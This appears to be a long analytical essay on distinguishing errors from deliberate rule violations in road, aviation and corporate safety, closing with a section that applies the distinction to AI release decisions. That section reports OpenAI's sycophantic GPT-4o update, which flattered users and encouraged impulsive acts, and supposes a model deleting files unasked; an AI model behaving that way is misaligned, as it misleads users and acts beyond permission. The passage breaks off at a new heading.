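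The survey has clear limits. Only six of the drivers regularly used a car with any kind of speed assistance, and they were all staff or students who had volunteered for research at the University of Sheffield. They also reported their attitudes and intentions in the same questionnaire, which probably inflates the link between the two. But the field trial shows that drivers did override the system, and that overriding was most common among those we would expect to favour it.

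Removing the override would stop deliberate speeding, but Rowe and colleagues cite a simulator study in which doing so could make it harder to overtake slow vehicles in some situations. Obeying the limit would then endanger a driver stuck on the wrong side of the road, just as obeying the emergency procedure endangered workers on Piper Alpha. Drivers may also refuse to buy or accept a car they cannot control in an emergency.

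Parker (2002), in *Changing drivers' attitudes to speeding*, argued that physical and technological measures were unlikely to change behaviour permanently while many drivers still found speeding acceptable. The override figures partly support her. But Rowe and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers in a speed-assistance trial still had weaker intentions to speed after it ended. If that result holds more widely, changing the design can also change attitudes, and organizations do not always need to persuade people before changing the equipment.

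## Can anyone reliably tell an error from a violation?

To match a remedy to a failure, one must first decide whether the failure was an error or a violation. The two often look identical from outside, so the decision depends on what the person knew and intended. Private pilots who fly into cloud are a good test case, because the same flight path can result from either.

A pilot flying by sight must stay clear of cloud and may not continue once visibility falls below a legal minimum. Pilots with little practice at flying on instruments can quickly become disoriented when they lose sight of the ground. AOPA, an American pilots' association, says that unintentional flights into cloud or poor visibility still cause more than one accident a month. In principle, a pilot who misreads the weather makes an error, and one who recognizes it and continues anyway commits a violation.

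Real cases can be harder to classify. *Understanding the Human Factors Associated With Visual Flight Rules Flight Into Instrument* (Detwiler, Holcomb and colleagues, 2008) describes a pilot in Minnesota who planned to take off before dawn in marginal weather. He told the briefer that he was "hoping to slide underneath it and then climb out". He lost height in a turn and hit trees. Investigators listed both his "improper decision" to attempt the flight and his "inadvertent" entry into conditions that required instruments among the contributing factors. He apparently entered the cloud unintentionally, after deliberately taking the risk of flying.

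### One word in the accident report

Detwiler and colleagues studied 609 American accidents of this kind from 1990 to 2004. About 80 per cent were fatal, compared with 19 per cent of other general aviation accidents. At least two pilots, each with about 16 hours of training in the method, classified every accident independently and then settled any disagreements. They classed the flight into bad weather as a violation in 458 cases and as a decision error, which is close to Reason's "mistake", in the other 151.

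Their choice closely followed a word that the accident investigators had already attached to the flight:

| Investigators' word | Decision error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | 135 | 2 |
| Continued | 6 | 221 |
| Attempted | 2 | 80 |
| Intentional | 0 | 60 |
| Other or unknown | 8 | 95 |

"Inadvertent" and "intentional" describe the pilot's state of mind, but "continued" describes only what the aircraft did. A pilot might continue because they didn't notice the visibility getting worse, so nearly half of the violations were classified by a word that could also describe an error.

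Most of the pilots had died, so investigators could seldom ask them what they had known. They could confirm that the pilot had received a weather briefing in only 42 per cent of the accidents, and for most of the rest they didn't know whether there had been one. Detwiler and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect that these pilots knew about the weather, because pilots have a duty to check it. But that duty doesn't show that they did know, and the researchers admit that it is difficult to establish what the pilots knew or understood.

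### What pilots thought they saw

A simulator lets researchers control the weather and question the pilot afterwards. In *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, Wiegmann and Goh (2000) gave 32 pilots without an instrument rating a simulated flight of about an hour across Illinois. After 45 minutes, visibility fell from five miles to two, below the legal minimum. The pilots then had five minutes to decide whether to divert, and 22 carried on.

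The pilots who diverted judged the visibility correctly on average. Those who carried on overestimated it by an average of 1.4 miles, putting it at about 3.4 miles. American rules usually require three miles, so the typical pilot who carried on seems to have believed the flight was still legal. If their estimates followed a bell curve, though, about a third of them put the visibility below three miles and carried on anyway. The simulator would have recorded the same actions from them as from the pilots who thought the flight was legal.

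The visibility estimate was the best predictor of a pilot's decision. Pilots who carried on also rated their own skill more highly (4.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3), although they had no more experience. These two measures and the pilots' reports of how often they took risks classified 87 per cent of them correctly, but predicting that everybody would continue would have been right for 69 per cent.

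The pilots gave their estimates after the flight, so some who had continued may have remembered the weather as better than it looked at the time. Most held only student certificates, and because the flight was simulated, they had no family waiting at the destination. The study could therefore easily understate motives such as wanting to get home.

*The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002) later tested one such motive, reluctance to waste the effort already put into a flight. If this motive kept pilots going, those who met bad weather late in the flight should have flown further into it. Instead, pilots who met it early flew longer before diverting and were more optimistic about the weather. Less experienced pilots also went further. Wiegmann and his colleagues concluded that poor assessment of the weather and lack of experience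 explain at least part of why pilots fly on into bad weather.

*Characteristics of pilots who report deliberate versus inadvertent visual flight into Instrument Meteorological Conditions* (Wiggins, Hunter and colleagues, 2012) examined 251 pilots' accounts of such flights. The pilot described entering those conditions as inadvertent in 145 accounts and as deliberate in 93. Deliberate entries made up 39 per cent of these 238 accounts, whereas Detwiler's raters classed 75 per cent of the accident flights as violations.

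Deliberate entries may be more dangerous and so more common among accidents. Pilots may also excuse themselves, or the raters may have mistaken misjudgement for intent. We can't tell from the figures how much each explanation contributes, but they show how much the proportion of violations can depend on who is asked and which flights are studied.

### Why drivers say they speed

Speeding poses the same problem on a much larger scale. Fylan and Christmas, in *Why do people speed and how might we stop them?*, reviewed the research and identified five reasons that drivers give. They don't match the categories of error and violation exactly:

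| Drivers' reason | What it covers | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| I'm unaware | Not knowing the limit or missing the sign | Unintended violation |
| I don't care | Thinking that everybody speeds, or that it is safe | Routine violation, perhaps with a mistaken belief |
| I don't control it | Being late, or having a car close behind | Situational violation |
| I get carried away | Anger or excitement | Unclear |
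| I like it | Enjoying speed, or valuing the time saved | Deliberate violation |

A clearer sign should help the first group and do little for the last. Fylan and Christmas recommend that designers of anti-speeding programmes decide which of the reasons each programme addresses. This is more precise than choosing between an error remedy and a violation remedy, and it doesn't require deciding which drivers deserve blame.

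The explanation "I get carried away" is the hardest to classify as an error or a violation. An angry driver may press the accelerator on purpose without having planned to speed when he set out, and may regret it a minute later. Drivers' explanations are also not always reliable, because "I didn't see the sign" is a more respectable excuse than "I like it".

Even the rule can be unclear. Detwiler and colleagues' standard example of a routine violation is driving 5 to 10 mph over the limit, which they note police often ignore. A driver may reasonably conclude that the real limit is the one police enforce.

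### Is "violation" a label for bad outcomes?

Some safety researchers object to the category itself. Dekker (2008) argues in *Just culture* that no act is culpable independently of its context and the language used to describe it. In his view, people make an act culpable by how they describe it, so what matters is who has the power to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of Dekker's book on the subject, imagines a prosecutor who claims to know a wilful violation when he sees one, and asks whether anybody does.

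*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) contrasts two views of rules. In the first, rules are fixed limits that managers impose on workers, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, workers are experts who develop and adapt rules locally, and competence is largely the ability to fit rules to varied situations. If the second view is right, some of what auditors record as violations is skilled work.

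Evidence from a large petrochemical plant in north-west England supports the second view. According to *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, only 30 per cent of the staff surveyed used the written procedures when solving problems, and 10 per cent when doing maintenance. More than half of the operators and 51 per cent of the managers relied on "black books", their own informal accounts of how to do the job. One reason workers gave was that the job would not get done if they followed the procedures to the letter. This makes it hard to treat every departure from the procedures as misconduct, though it doesn't show that the black books were safe.

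Workers can also face criticism whatever they do, which Dekker (2003) calls a double bind in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*. After an accident, critics can call workers inflexible for following a procedure they needed to adapt, or accuse them of a violation if they adapted it and failed. Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, similarly questions the habit of tightening regulations after a disaster, because it assumes that the rules were good and the people who broke them were wrong.

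Outcomes affect these judgements. At the Battle of Copenhagen, Nelson ignored an order to disengage, and he won. If he had lost, the same decision might have ended his career. Reason counts his disobedience as a correct violation but admits that in war, usually only the result determines whether a deviation was correct.

Reason sometimes uses "violation" loosely. He writes that the crew of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, committed violations. Sailing with the doors open broke shipping regulations, but the master assumed they were shut because nobody had reported otherwise, and he could not check from the bridge. He did not commit a violation if the definition requires breaking a rule deliberately.

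These objections are strong against labels that investigators apply after an accident, especially when punishment depends on them, but weaker against the distinction itself. Whether a pilot deserves punishment depends on somebody's standard, but he either saw the cloud before he entered it or didn't, even if nobody can now find out. Hale and Borys would keep rules, but they propose that organizations continually monitor and adapt them in regular discussion with the people who have to follow them.

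### When breaking a rule is safe

In *A cognitive approach to safe violations*, Besnard and Greathead examine a nuclear accident and an aircraft crash-landing, and argue that violations don't always make a system less safe. They think much depends on how accurately workers understand the system. A good understanding can let them depart from a procedure that doesn't fit an emergency, but workers who misunderstand the system may remove its most important protection.

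This helps explain why breaking the rules saved the divers on Piper Alpha but led to disaster at Chernobyl, where the operators misunderstood the reactor. Both groups broke rules deliberately, so no one could have predicted from intent alone which violation would be safe.

People can be as confident in a wrong understanding as in a right one. The simulator pilots who overestimated the visibility also rated their own skill more highly. An organization that told workers to break rules whenever they understood the situation would therefore give some of its most dangerous people the most freedom. It would do better to test workers' understanding beforehand, for example in a simulator, and to decide in advance which rules allow exceptions.

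### Recording intent before anything goes wrong

Researchers can avoid much of the influence of outcomes by studying intent in everyday work, as cockpit observers do when they record noncompliance on routine flights. The observers have to infer some of the intent, but they know of no crash that might make the crew's choices look worse.

Routine observation also gives accident investigators a baseline. Observers at airlines recorded intentional noncompliance on about half of ordinary flights, so investigators who looked equally hard would find it on about half of accident flights even if it had nothing to do with accidents. Finding that a crew broke a rule is therefore weak evidence that breaking it caused the crash.

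Another option is to ask people, particularly if they have no reason to fear answering. A simulator instructor could ask pilots to estimate visibility just before they decide whether to divert. Continuing after a low estimate would suggest a violation, and continuing after a high one would suggest an error. Asking before the decision would avoid relying on memories that pilots might adjust afterwards, though the question might make them look more carefully.

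An organization can act on the answers without blaming anyone, as the air force command in Cord and Powell's study did when it simplified its checklists. Hudson and colleagues say that most violations can be prevented by changing the rule or by avoiding the problem that leads people to break it. Both approaches depend on knowing that the crew meant to skip the step, because a crew that forgot it might need a reminder instead.

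Accepting that rules are imperfect also doesn't mean tolerating every breach. *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done” legitimize non-compliance?*, from the Norwegian industry body Norsk Industri, answers no and advises workers to "follow the rules, and if you can't, then speak up". This advice works only where speaking up is safe and somebody has time to listen. It would not have helped the Piper Alpha divers, who had to decide during a fire.

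### Do independent coders agree?

If the distinction is usable, two trained people who read the same report should usually classify it the same way. *Noncompliance and Decision-Making of Airline Pilots* would be a natural place to test this. The researchers took a random sample of 200 reports from 2019 in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, where crews describe their own incidents, and coded each as intentional or unintentional noncompliance. They also coded whether the crew's decision was deliberate and whether it showed adaptive expertise, the ability to adjust to a new situation.

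Intentional noncompliance was strongly associated with adaptive behaviour, and unintentional noncompliance mostly with non-deliberate actions. The first result agrees with the view that skilled workers often adapt rules. The second is less informative because "intentional" and "deliberate" are nearly the same judgement. The study's summary doesn't include how often the coders agreed about intent, so it doesn't show that others would classify the 200 reports the same way. The consensus codes in the study of flight into cloud have a similar limitation, since they don't show how often the raters disagreed at first.

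A simple percentage would not be enough anyway, because coders sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each call 75 per cent of cases violations, as the raters of the cloud accidents did in the end. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on .75² + .25², or 62.5 per cent, of cases. If they actually agreed on 80 per cent, their kappa would be (.80 − .625) / .375, or about .47, which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

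Coders can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If both treated every "continued" flight as deliberate, they would agree perfectly but could misclassify the pilots who never noticed the weather. The cockpit observers' rule about repeatedly missed callouts has the same weakness. Such rules make coding more consistent, but making it more accurate requires evidence of what people knew.

So the evidence doesn't show that trained people can reliably tell errors from violations using written reports. They probably can in clear cases, such as when a pilot announces that he will ignore an instruction. It is harder when the report describes what someone did but not why.

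### Deliberate acts that rest on a mistake

Some cases would still belong to both categories even with better evidence about intent. A person may knowingly break a rule because he is wrong about the danger. This is close to what Reason calls a misvention, and it may be common. He writes in his chapter that habitual violators tend to overestimate their skill and their control over risky situations, and to underestimate the chance that breaking a rule will lead to harm.

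The pilots in the study by Wiggins and colleagues fit this description. Among those without an instrument rating, pilots who entered cloud deliberately saw less risk in it and tolerated more risk than pilots who entered by accident. They also tended to have experienced such conditions before, which suggests that surviving may have led them to underestimate the risk.

Survival is poor evidence of safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot thinks it equally likely that flying into cloud kills 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 10,000. He then does it ten times and survives. If the higher risk is correct, the chance of ten safe flights is .99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If the lower risk is correct, it is 99.9 per cent. His belief in the higher risk should therefore fall only from 50 to about 48 per cent. A pilot who concludes from ten safe flights that cloud is harmless has made a mistake,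 even though he flies into it deliberately.

Similar mistakes occur in other work. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) observed road maintenance workers and distinguished risks that good practice can't fully control from risks whose known consequences the workers underestimate. Better information can do more to reduce the second kind.

Whether information is enough depends on what the person stands to gain. Reason describes violating as a weighing of perceived benefits against perceived costs. In a simple version, someone breaks a rule when

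*B* > *pL*

where *B* is the benefit, *L* the loss if things go wrong and *p* the probability of loss as that person sees it. Let the loss be 1,000 for two pilots who both put the risk at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. Each sees an expected cost of 1. The true cost is 10.

If getting home tonight is worth 5 to the first pilot, he will continue as long as he misjudges the risk and divert once he knows the truth. If it is worth 20 to the second, correcting her belief won't stop her. She also needs less reason to continue, which a hotel room and a relaxed employer could give her, or a larger penalty for continuing. An investigator could therefore ask whether the person would have done the same thing knowing the real danger. A "no" suggests that information would be enough, while a "yes" suggests that the person's motives or situation must change.

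Wiegmann and colleagues recommend training pilots to evaluate weather as well as addressing their attitudes to risk. Some evidence suggests that better information alone can backfire. Detwiler and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots with higher-resolution weather displays were more likely to fly into, under or through bad weather. In other research they cite, pilots admitted that such displays would make them more willing to fly close to it. A sharper display can give pilots a more accurate idea of where a storm is while making them overconfident about getting past it. More encouragingly, the same review mentions that some pilots learned to use the displays to plan a route around bad weather instead of picking their way through.

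## Does the distinction hold when an organization makes the decision?

A driver commits a violation when he knows the rule, knows what he is doing and does it anyway. When a company sells a dangerous product, one employee may know about the hazard, another may know the rule, and a third may give the approval. An investigator can ask a surviving pilot whether he meant to fly into cloud, but there may be nobody at the company whose answer would settle whether the sale was an error or a violation.

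Intention is also harder to locate. Sometimes a few executives make the decision, and they can intend to break a rule just as a driver can. But companies also decide by procedure. If every product that passes five tests goes on sale automatically, nobody decides to accept a hazard that the tests don't cover. Whoever chose the tests, perhaps years earlier, came closest to intending it.

### A board approves a pump

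Suppose a company makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. Its rules require the board to review every known serious hazard before a new model goes on sale. Two engineers find that the new pump sometimes keeps running after a nurse presses "stop", and they describe the fault on page 70 of a test report. A manager condenses the report to two pages for the board and doesn't mention the fault. The board approves the pump.

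The company has broken its own rule, but the directors didn't know that, so their violation was unintended. The engineers reported the fault and may have assumed that the board had accepted it. Whether anybody broke the rule deliberately depends on the manager:

| Why the manager left the fault out | Type of failure | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| He meant to include it but forgot | Lapse | A compulsory section on known hazards |
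| He wrongly thought it too rare to matter | Mistake | A clear definition of "serious" |
| He feared that the board would delay the launch | Violation | Pay that doesn't depend on the launch date |

The board would receive the same two pages in all three cases. Having the engineers check the summary before it goes to the board could work in all of them. Teaching the directors about pumps would not have helped, because they never saw the fault. They might still share the blame if they had made it clear they didn't want to hear about problems.

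If the summary had described the fault and the board had approved the pump anyway, nobody would have broken the rule, which requires only a review. Patients would still have faced the same danger. This would be an accepted risk within the rules, meaning a hazard that decision-makers know about and accept without breaking any rule then in force. Organizations have more opportunity to accept risks this way than drivers do, because they often write their own rules.

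One person's violation can also cause another person's error, as when the manager hides the fault and the directors misjudge the pump. A planner's mistake can likewise cause a violation. If the planner underestimates how long testing will take, technicians may skip a test to meet the deadline, which is a situational violation that better planning would have prevented.

Information can be lost even when everybody is honest. Suppose three people summarize the report in turn, and each keeps any given hazard 90 per cent of the time. The chance that a hazard reaches the board is .9³, or about 73 per cent, so more than a quarter of hazards are lost by accident. A manager who hides one deliberately can pass it off as an ordinary omission. The board, like the master of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, may assume that nothing is wrong because nobody has reported a problem.

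### Knowledge, motivation and climate at work

Research on workplace safety has looked at some of the same causes in individuals and in groups. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled studies from factories, hospitals, oil platforms and other workplaces. They distinguished safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, from accidents and injuries. "Compliance" in their analysis means the safe behaviour that employers generally require. They corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement:

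| | Safe behaviour | Compliance | Accidents and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | .61 | .60 | −.11 (not significant) |
| Safety motivation | .57 | .44 | Too few studies |
| Safety climate, as individuals see it | .49 | .48 | −.14 |
| Safety climate, averaged over a group | .51 | .40 | −.39 |

Compliance was related to knowledge at least as closely as to motivation, although the traditional account predicts that it should depend mainly on motivation. The ranking is uncertain, because the intervals overlap (.50 to .71 for knowledge and .20 to .68 for motivation) and the uncorrected correlations were almost equal, at .46 and .47. The studies also don't distinguish a worker who decided not to wear a harness from one who forgot it or didn't know he needed one. So they show that knowledge and motivation are both correlated with following safety rules, but not which of them prevents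 deliberate violations.

Climate was much more closely related to accidents in groups than in individuals. Accidents are rare, so luck weakens the correlation more for individuals than for groups, which could explain the difference without any special effect of climate on groups. Biased self-reports are an unlikely explanation. Among individuals, climate was related slightly more closely to recorded accidents (−.20) than to accidents that workers reported themselves (−.13), and such bias would produce the opposite pattern.

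*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites an American government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers in a poor safety climate hide more injuries, climate may matter more than injury records suggest.

This research doesn't compare errors with violations, but the earlier study of airline crews linked positive views of safety culture to fewer violations and better handling of errors. Together, the studies are reasonable evidence that climate influences both errors and violations within working groups. But they concern how people do their jobs, not how executives decide what the company will do.

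### When do firms break rules?

*Selectivity in Organizational Rule Violations* (Lehman and Ramanujam, 2009) proposes that organizations are more likely to break rules when their performance falls below the level they aspire to. Managers then look for ways to make up the shortfall, some of which break rules.

Lehman and Ramanujam also argue that organizations are selective about which rules they break. One influence is structural secrecy, where the way an organization divides up its work hides information, as in the pump example. Others are how closely a violation is tied to its consequences, how easily somebody can enforce the rule, how far the rule prescribes a procedure, and how the rule connects with other rules. If they are right, a company's good record on one rule is weak evidence that it follows another. The nurses who skipped more identity checks than nurses on other wards were similarly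 selective, because they did not skip more of the other steps. However, Lehman and Ramanujam offer only a theory and have no data to test it.

Harris and Bromiley (2005), in *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance*, tested two related ideas, that firms misreport their finances when they perform poorly and when their chief executives stand to gain. They began with American firms that had corrected their published accounts because of irregularities between January 1997 and June 2002. They then matched 435 of these firms with 435 others of similar size in the same industries. Their main results were:

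- Moving from no stock options to pay entirely in options more than doubled the probability of misreporting. Most of the increase came when options exceeded 76 per cent of pay. Bonuses had no significant effect.
- Firms far below their industry's average return on assets were more likely to misreport. For the worst performers, the predicted probability over five years was 45 per cent.
- Firms that fell further below their own past performance were not significantly more likely to misreport, but firms that rose far above it were.

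Harris and Bromiley suspect that an exceptional year creates a target that the firm can't honestly reach again. *Why “Good” Firms do Bad Things* (2010) also found more illegal activity among large American manufacturers that performed above their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations. Success, as well as falling short, can therefore lead firms to break rules, so a safety regulator who watched only struggling firms would miss some of the risk.

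Harris and Bromiley's journal article, *Incentives to Cheat* (2007), measured accounting "irregularities," which include material errors as well as fraud. According to INFORMS, the article's publisher, only about one in ten of the corrections was linked to fraud and illegal practices. The other causes included aggressive accounting, oversights and misinterpreted accounting rules.

Options probably also increase corrections that nobody has classed as fraud. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that firms paying no options made 100 corrections, 10 of which involved fraud. If paying entirely in options doubled the total to 200 and affected only fraud, frauds would have to rise from 10 to 110. Fraud would then make up more than half of the corrections at those firms, which is hard to reconcile with one in ten overall unless investigators missed most of it. Some of the extra corrections not classed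 as fraud may reflect aggressive accounting that executives chose knowingly, but others may be errors that staff made under pressure to produce good figures.

The study supports the claim that incentives affect what firms do, but it can't show that they affect only violations and not errors. It also counts only misreporting that somebody discovered. Auditors and investors may look harder at a firm in trouble, which could exaggerate the link between poor performance and misreporting.

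### Calculation, disagreement and incompetence

The nearest thing to the distinction between errors and violations in research on companies comes from Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who in 1984 described three reasons why firms break regulations:

| Reason | What happens | Nearest category for an individual | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Managers expect to gain more than they will lose | Violation for gain | Inspections and penalties that remove the gain |
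| Disagreement | Managers think the rule is unreasonable | Violation on principle, or because the rule doesn't fit the work | Persuade the managers, or change the rule |
| Incompetence | The firm doesn't know the rule, or fails to organize itself to follow it | Error or unintended violation | Advice, training and better management |

The first reason is that a firm can weigh the benefits of breaking a rule against the costs, as Reason describes people doing. Suppose skipping a test saves $200,000, the fine is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent. The expected fine is $100,000, so a calculating firm skips the test. If inspections doubled the chance of being caught, the expected fine would rise to $200,000 and the firm would gain nothing by skipping the test. A firm that had never heard of the test would skip it either way, and would need to be told about it.

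So deliberate violations fall into two groups with different remedies. A larger fine could deter a calculating firm but might only make managers who think the rule is foolish oppose it more. Fylan and Christmas divided drivers' reasons for speeding in much the same way. One company can have all three reasons at once, as when its lawyers misread a rule, its engineers consider it pointless and its finance department knows the fines are small.

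Scholz (1997) later described two findings that are hard to explain if firms decide whether to comply purely by weighing costs and benefits. Safety improves in American workplaces after inspectors impose a penalty, but the size of the penalty makes little difference. Cooperative enforcement also reduces injuries more than enforcement that relies on deterrence. One explanation is that a penalty works partly by making senior managers notice a hazard they had neglected. In that case, a remedy meant for violations would also correct errors.

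A regulator can use Kagan and Scholz's scheme to decide what to try, but the scheme isn't evidence that each remedy works best on the firms it is meant for. To test that properly, researchers would need to classify firms by why they broke a rule, assign different remedies to firms of each type, and see which firms improved. The large reviews of corporate deterrence did not divide firms this way.

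### Do laws, inspections and penalties deter firms?

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies on whether legal measures reduce offending by companies and their managers. They analysed two kinds of result separately. A correlation relates the amount of a measure, such as the number of inspections, to the amount of offending. A standardized difference compares two groups, such as firms with and without a measure, in standard deviations. These are their results for companies from studies that compared firms at one time, with positive numbers meaning less offending:

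| Measure | Type of result | Number of results | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference | 5 | .02 (−.00 to .04) |
| Penalties | Correlation | 10 | .08 (−.02 to .18) |
| Penalties | Difference | 5 | .20 (−1.10 to 1.50) |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Correlation | 18 | −.06 (−.18 to .06) |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | Difference | 8 | .87 (.44 to 1.30) |
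| Several measures together | Correlation | 6 | .11 (.01 to .22) |

The two results for regulatory policy contradict each other. If the groups are equal in size, a difference of .87 corresponds to a correlation of about .40, yet the average correlation in the 18 studies that reported one was slightly below zero. In the review's summary, regulatory policy has a significant effect only on individuals, which doesn't fit the .87. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a shorter version of the review based on 80 effects from 58 studies, reports a significant but inconsistent effect on companies.

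The way researchers measure offending may explain part of the contradiction. Vaughan, in *Toward Understanding Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, lists the records available for judging regulators, such as enforcement actions, convictions and penalties. These records show what regulators found. An agency that inspects more often will probably find more offences, and it may also send its inspectors to the worst firms. Either would make inspections look useless or even harmful. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that heavy regulation may provoke some firms into defiance, but they call this conjecture.

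Studies that followed offending over time might have settled the question, but there were too few. For companies, the review could pool only two such results on penalties and six on regulatory policy, and none of the averages was statistically significant.

Combining several measures was the only approach with a small but significant effect on both individuals (.10) and companies (.11). A correlation of .11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in offending. Across all the categories, 4 of the 25 average effects were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

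Other features of the evidence call for caution about even these effects:

- Where the reviewers could compare them, experiments found weaker deterrence than other designs, and studies that controlled for other influences found less than studies that did not.
- Deterrence mostly looked stronger when people reported their own offending than when researchers used official data. Some studies measured only what people said they would do.
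- About 48 per cent of the effects concerned environmental offences and 30 per cent financial ones. Only 7 per cent concerned workplace safety, and under 1 per cent consumer safety.

Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praised the reviewers' diligence but agreed that the studies they reviewed have limits for most of the tests. So the reviews don't show that penalties fail. The interval for penalties in the table runs from a slightly harmful effect to a correlation of .18, which would be a worthwhile benefit.

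If Kagan and Scholz were right, we would also expect weak average effects. Suppose that a third of offences come from calculation, a third from disagreement and a third from incompetence, and that each remedy halves the offences it suits and leaves the rest unchanged. Penalties alone would then reduce offences by about 17 per cent, and all three remedies together by 50 per cent. The advantage of combined measures fits this example, but it would also appear if regulators put more effort into combined programmes.

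A regulator who doesn't know a firm's reason can try the remedies in order. Schell-Busey and colleagues point to responsive regulation, which Braithwaite advocates. Regulators generally begin with persuasion and advice, then move on to penalties if a firm still doesn't comply. The regulator doesn't have to judge intent at the start, and neither did the hospital that spoke to staff about hand-washing before it fined them. But a calculating firm can go on offending until the penalties begin, which may be too late if one failure could kill many people.

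### Which findings carry over to firms?

No study here counts a firm's errors and violations separately and tests whether they vary together, so we have no direct evidence that they form separate patterns in firms. Researchers could test this by classifying several years of late or false safety reports from a few hundred companies, if they had enough internal documents to establish who knew what. The gap may be partly due to the field's origins. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and Van Rooij, 2026) traces many of the field's main ideas about compliance and enforcement to criminology, which studies offenders more than people who make honest mistakes.

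The evidence on causes is better for violations than for errors, as it was for drivers. Pay and performance seem to influence whether firms publish false accounts, although some of those accounts are false by mistake. It is plausible that firms' errors come mainly from a lack of knowledge or competence, but the support for this is largely an analogy with individuals and Kagan and Scholz's scheme. The evidence on safety climate and work pressure suggests instead that errors and violations share causes. In Christian and colleagues' analysis, groups under more work pressure complied less (−.38) and had more accidents (.33).

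The claim that errors and violations need different remedies has the weakest support. The deterrence reviews compare remedies but not types of failure, and Scholz's findings suggest that penalties may work partly by informing managers.

The distinction still applies to each person who contributes to a company's decision. In the pump example, an investigator can ask what the engineers reported, why the manager left the fault out and what the directors had asked to hear. Depending on the answers, each of them may need a different remedy, so calling the company's decision an error or a violation is a poor guide to what should change.

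## What does it imply for decisions to release AI models?

An AI company deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position as the board that approved the infusion pump. Staff test the model and summarize the results, and somebody then decides whether to release it to the public or to the company's own employees. One hazard they test for is misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving users or hiding what it can do. Misalignment is a fault in the product, like the pump that keeps running after a nurse presses "stop", whereas the errors and violations that matter here are those of the people who release the model.

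### Four kinds of release decision

Most releases that turn out badly can be classified by whether the decision-makers knew of the hazard and whether the release broke a rule in force at the time.

| | Broke a rule | Broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of the hazard | Violation | Accepted risk within the rules |
| Did not know of it | Unintended violation | Error |

Suppose a model sometimes deletes users' files without asking. If the company's tests missed this and no rule covers it, releasing the model is an error. If the tests missed it but a company rule forbids releasing such a model, the release is an unintended violation. If executives have read about the deletions and release the model anyway, they are committing a violation if there is such a rule, and otherwise accepting a risk.

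The table gives only an initial classification, because knowing about a hazard is different from knowing about a rule. A team that deliberately skips a compulsory test commits a violation even if it knows of no hazard. An executive who knows about the hazard but has never heard of the rule commits an unintended violation. People can also know about a hazard and underestimate it, so a decision to accept a risk may rest on a mistake, as some deliberate violations do.

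An accepted risk is as deliberate as a violation, so some of the research on violations should apply to it. Executives can weigh benefits against dangers, copy their competitors or respond to how the company pays them, whether or not they are breaking a rule. In Rowe and colleagues' survey of teenagers, for example, attitude also predicted intentions to drive while very tired, which often breaks no specific law.

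Much of the research is about getting people to follow rules, by detecting violations, punishing them or making procedures easier to follow. These measures don't help when nobody has broken a rule. A company could pass every audit and still release a model that it knows to be dangerous, if no rule forbids it.

### An update that testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

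OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

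Willison (2025), an outside commentator, thought OpenAI's biggest failure was overruling its expert testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. OpenAI says much the same. Although they largely agree on the facts, the decision is still hard to classify as an error or a violation.

It looks mostly like an error, and specifically a mistake, because OpenAI did what it planned to do but had misread the evidence. The testers' doubts bring it closer to an accepted risk, and how much closer depends on what they told the decision-makers. Testers identify a hazard if they warn that the model will agree with a user who wants to stop taking his medicine, but not if they only say that its tone is odd. On OpenAI's account, the doubts were closer to a remark about tone, since some testers were more worried about tone and style and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy.

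The release doesn't seem to have broken a rule about releases. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but problems of this kind did not normally block a launch. As well as adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI then promised to treat deception, personality and other behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. If it ignored similar doubts now, it might well be violating its own commitment, even if the facts and its reasoning were the same as before.

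All of this comes from OpenAI, which, like a speeding driver, has a reason to say it missed a problem rather than admit it knowingly took a risk. But the company volunteered the testers' doubts, which make it look worse, so its account is probably fairly reliable on that point.

### A reported test in India

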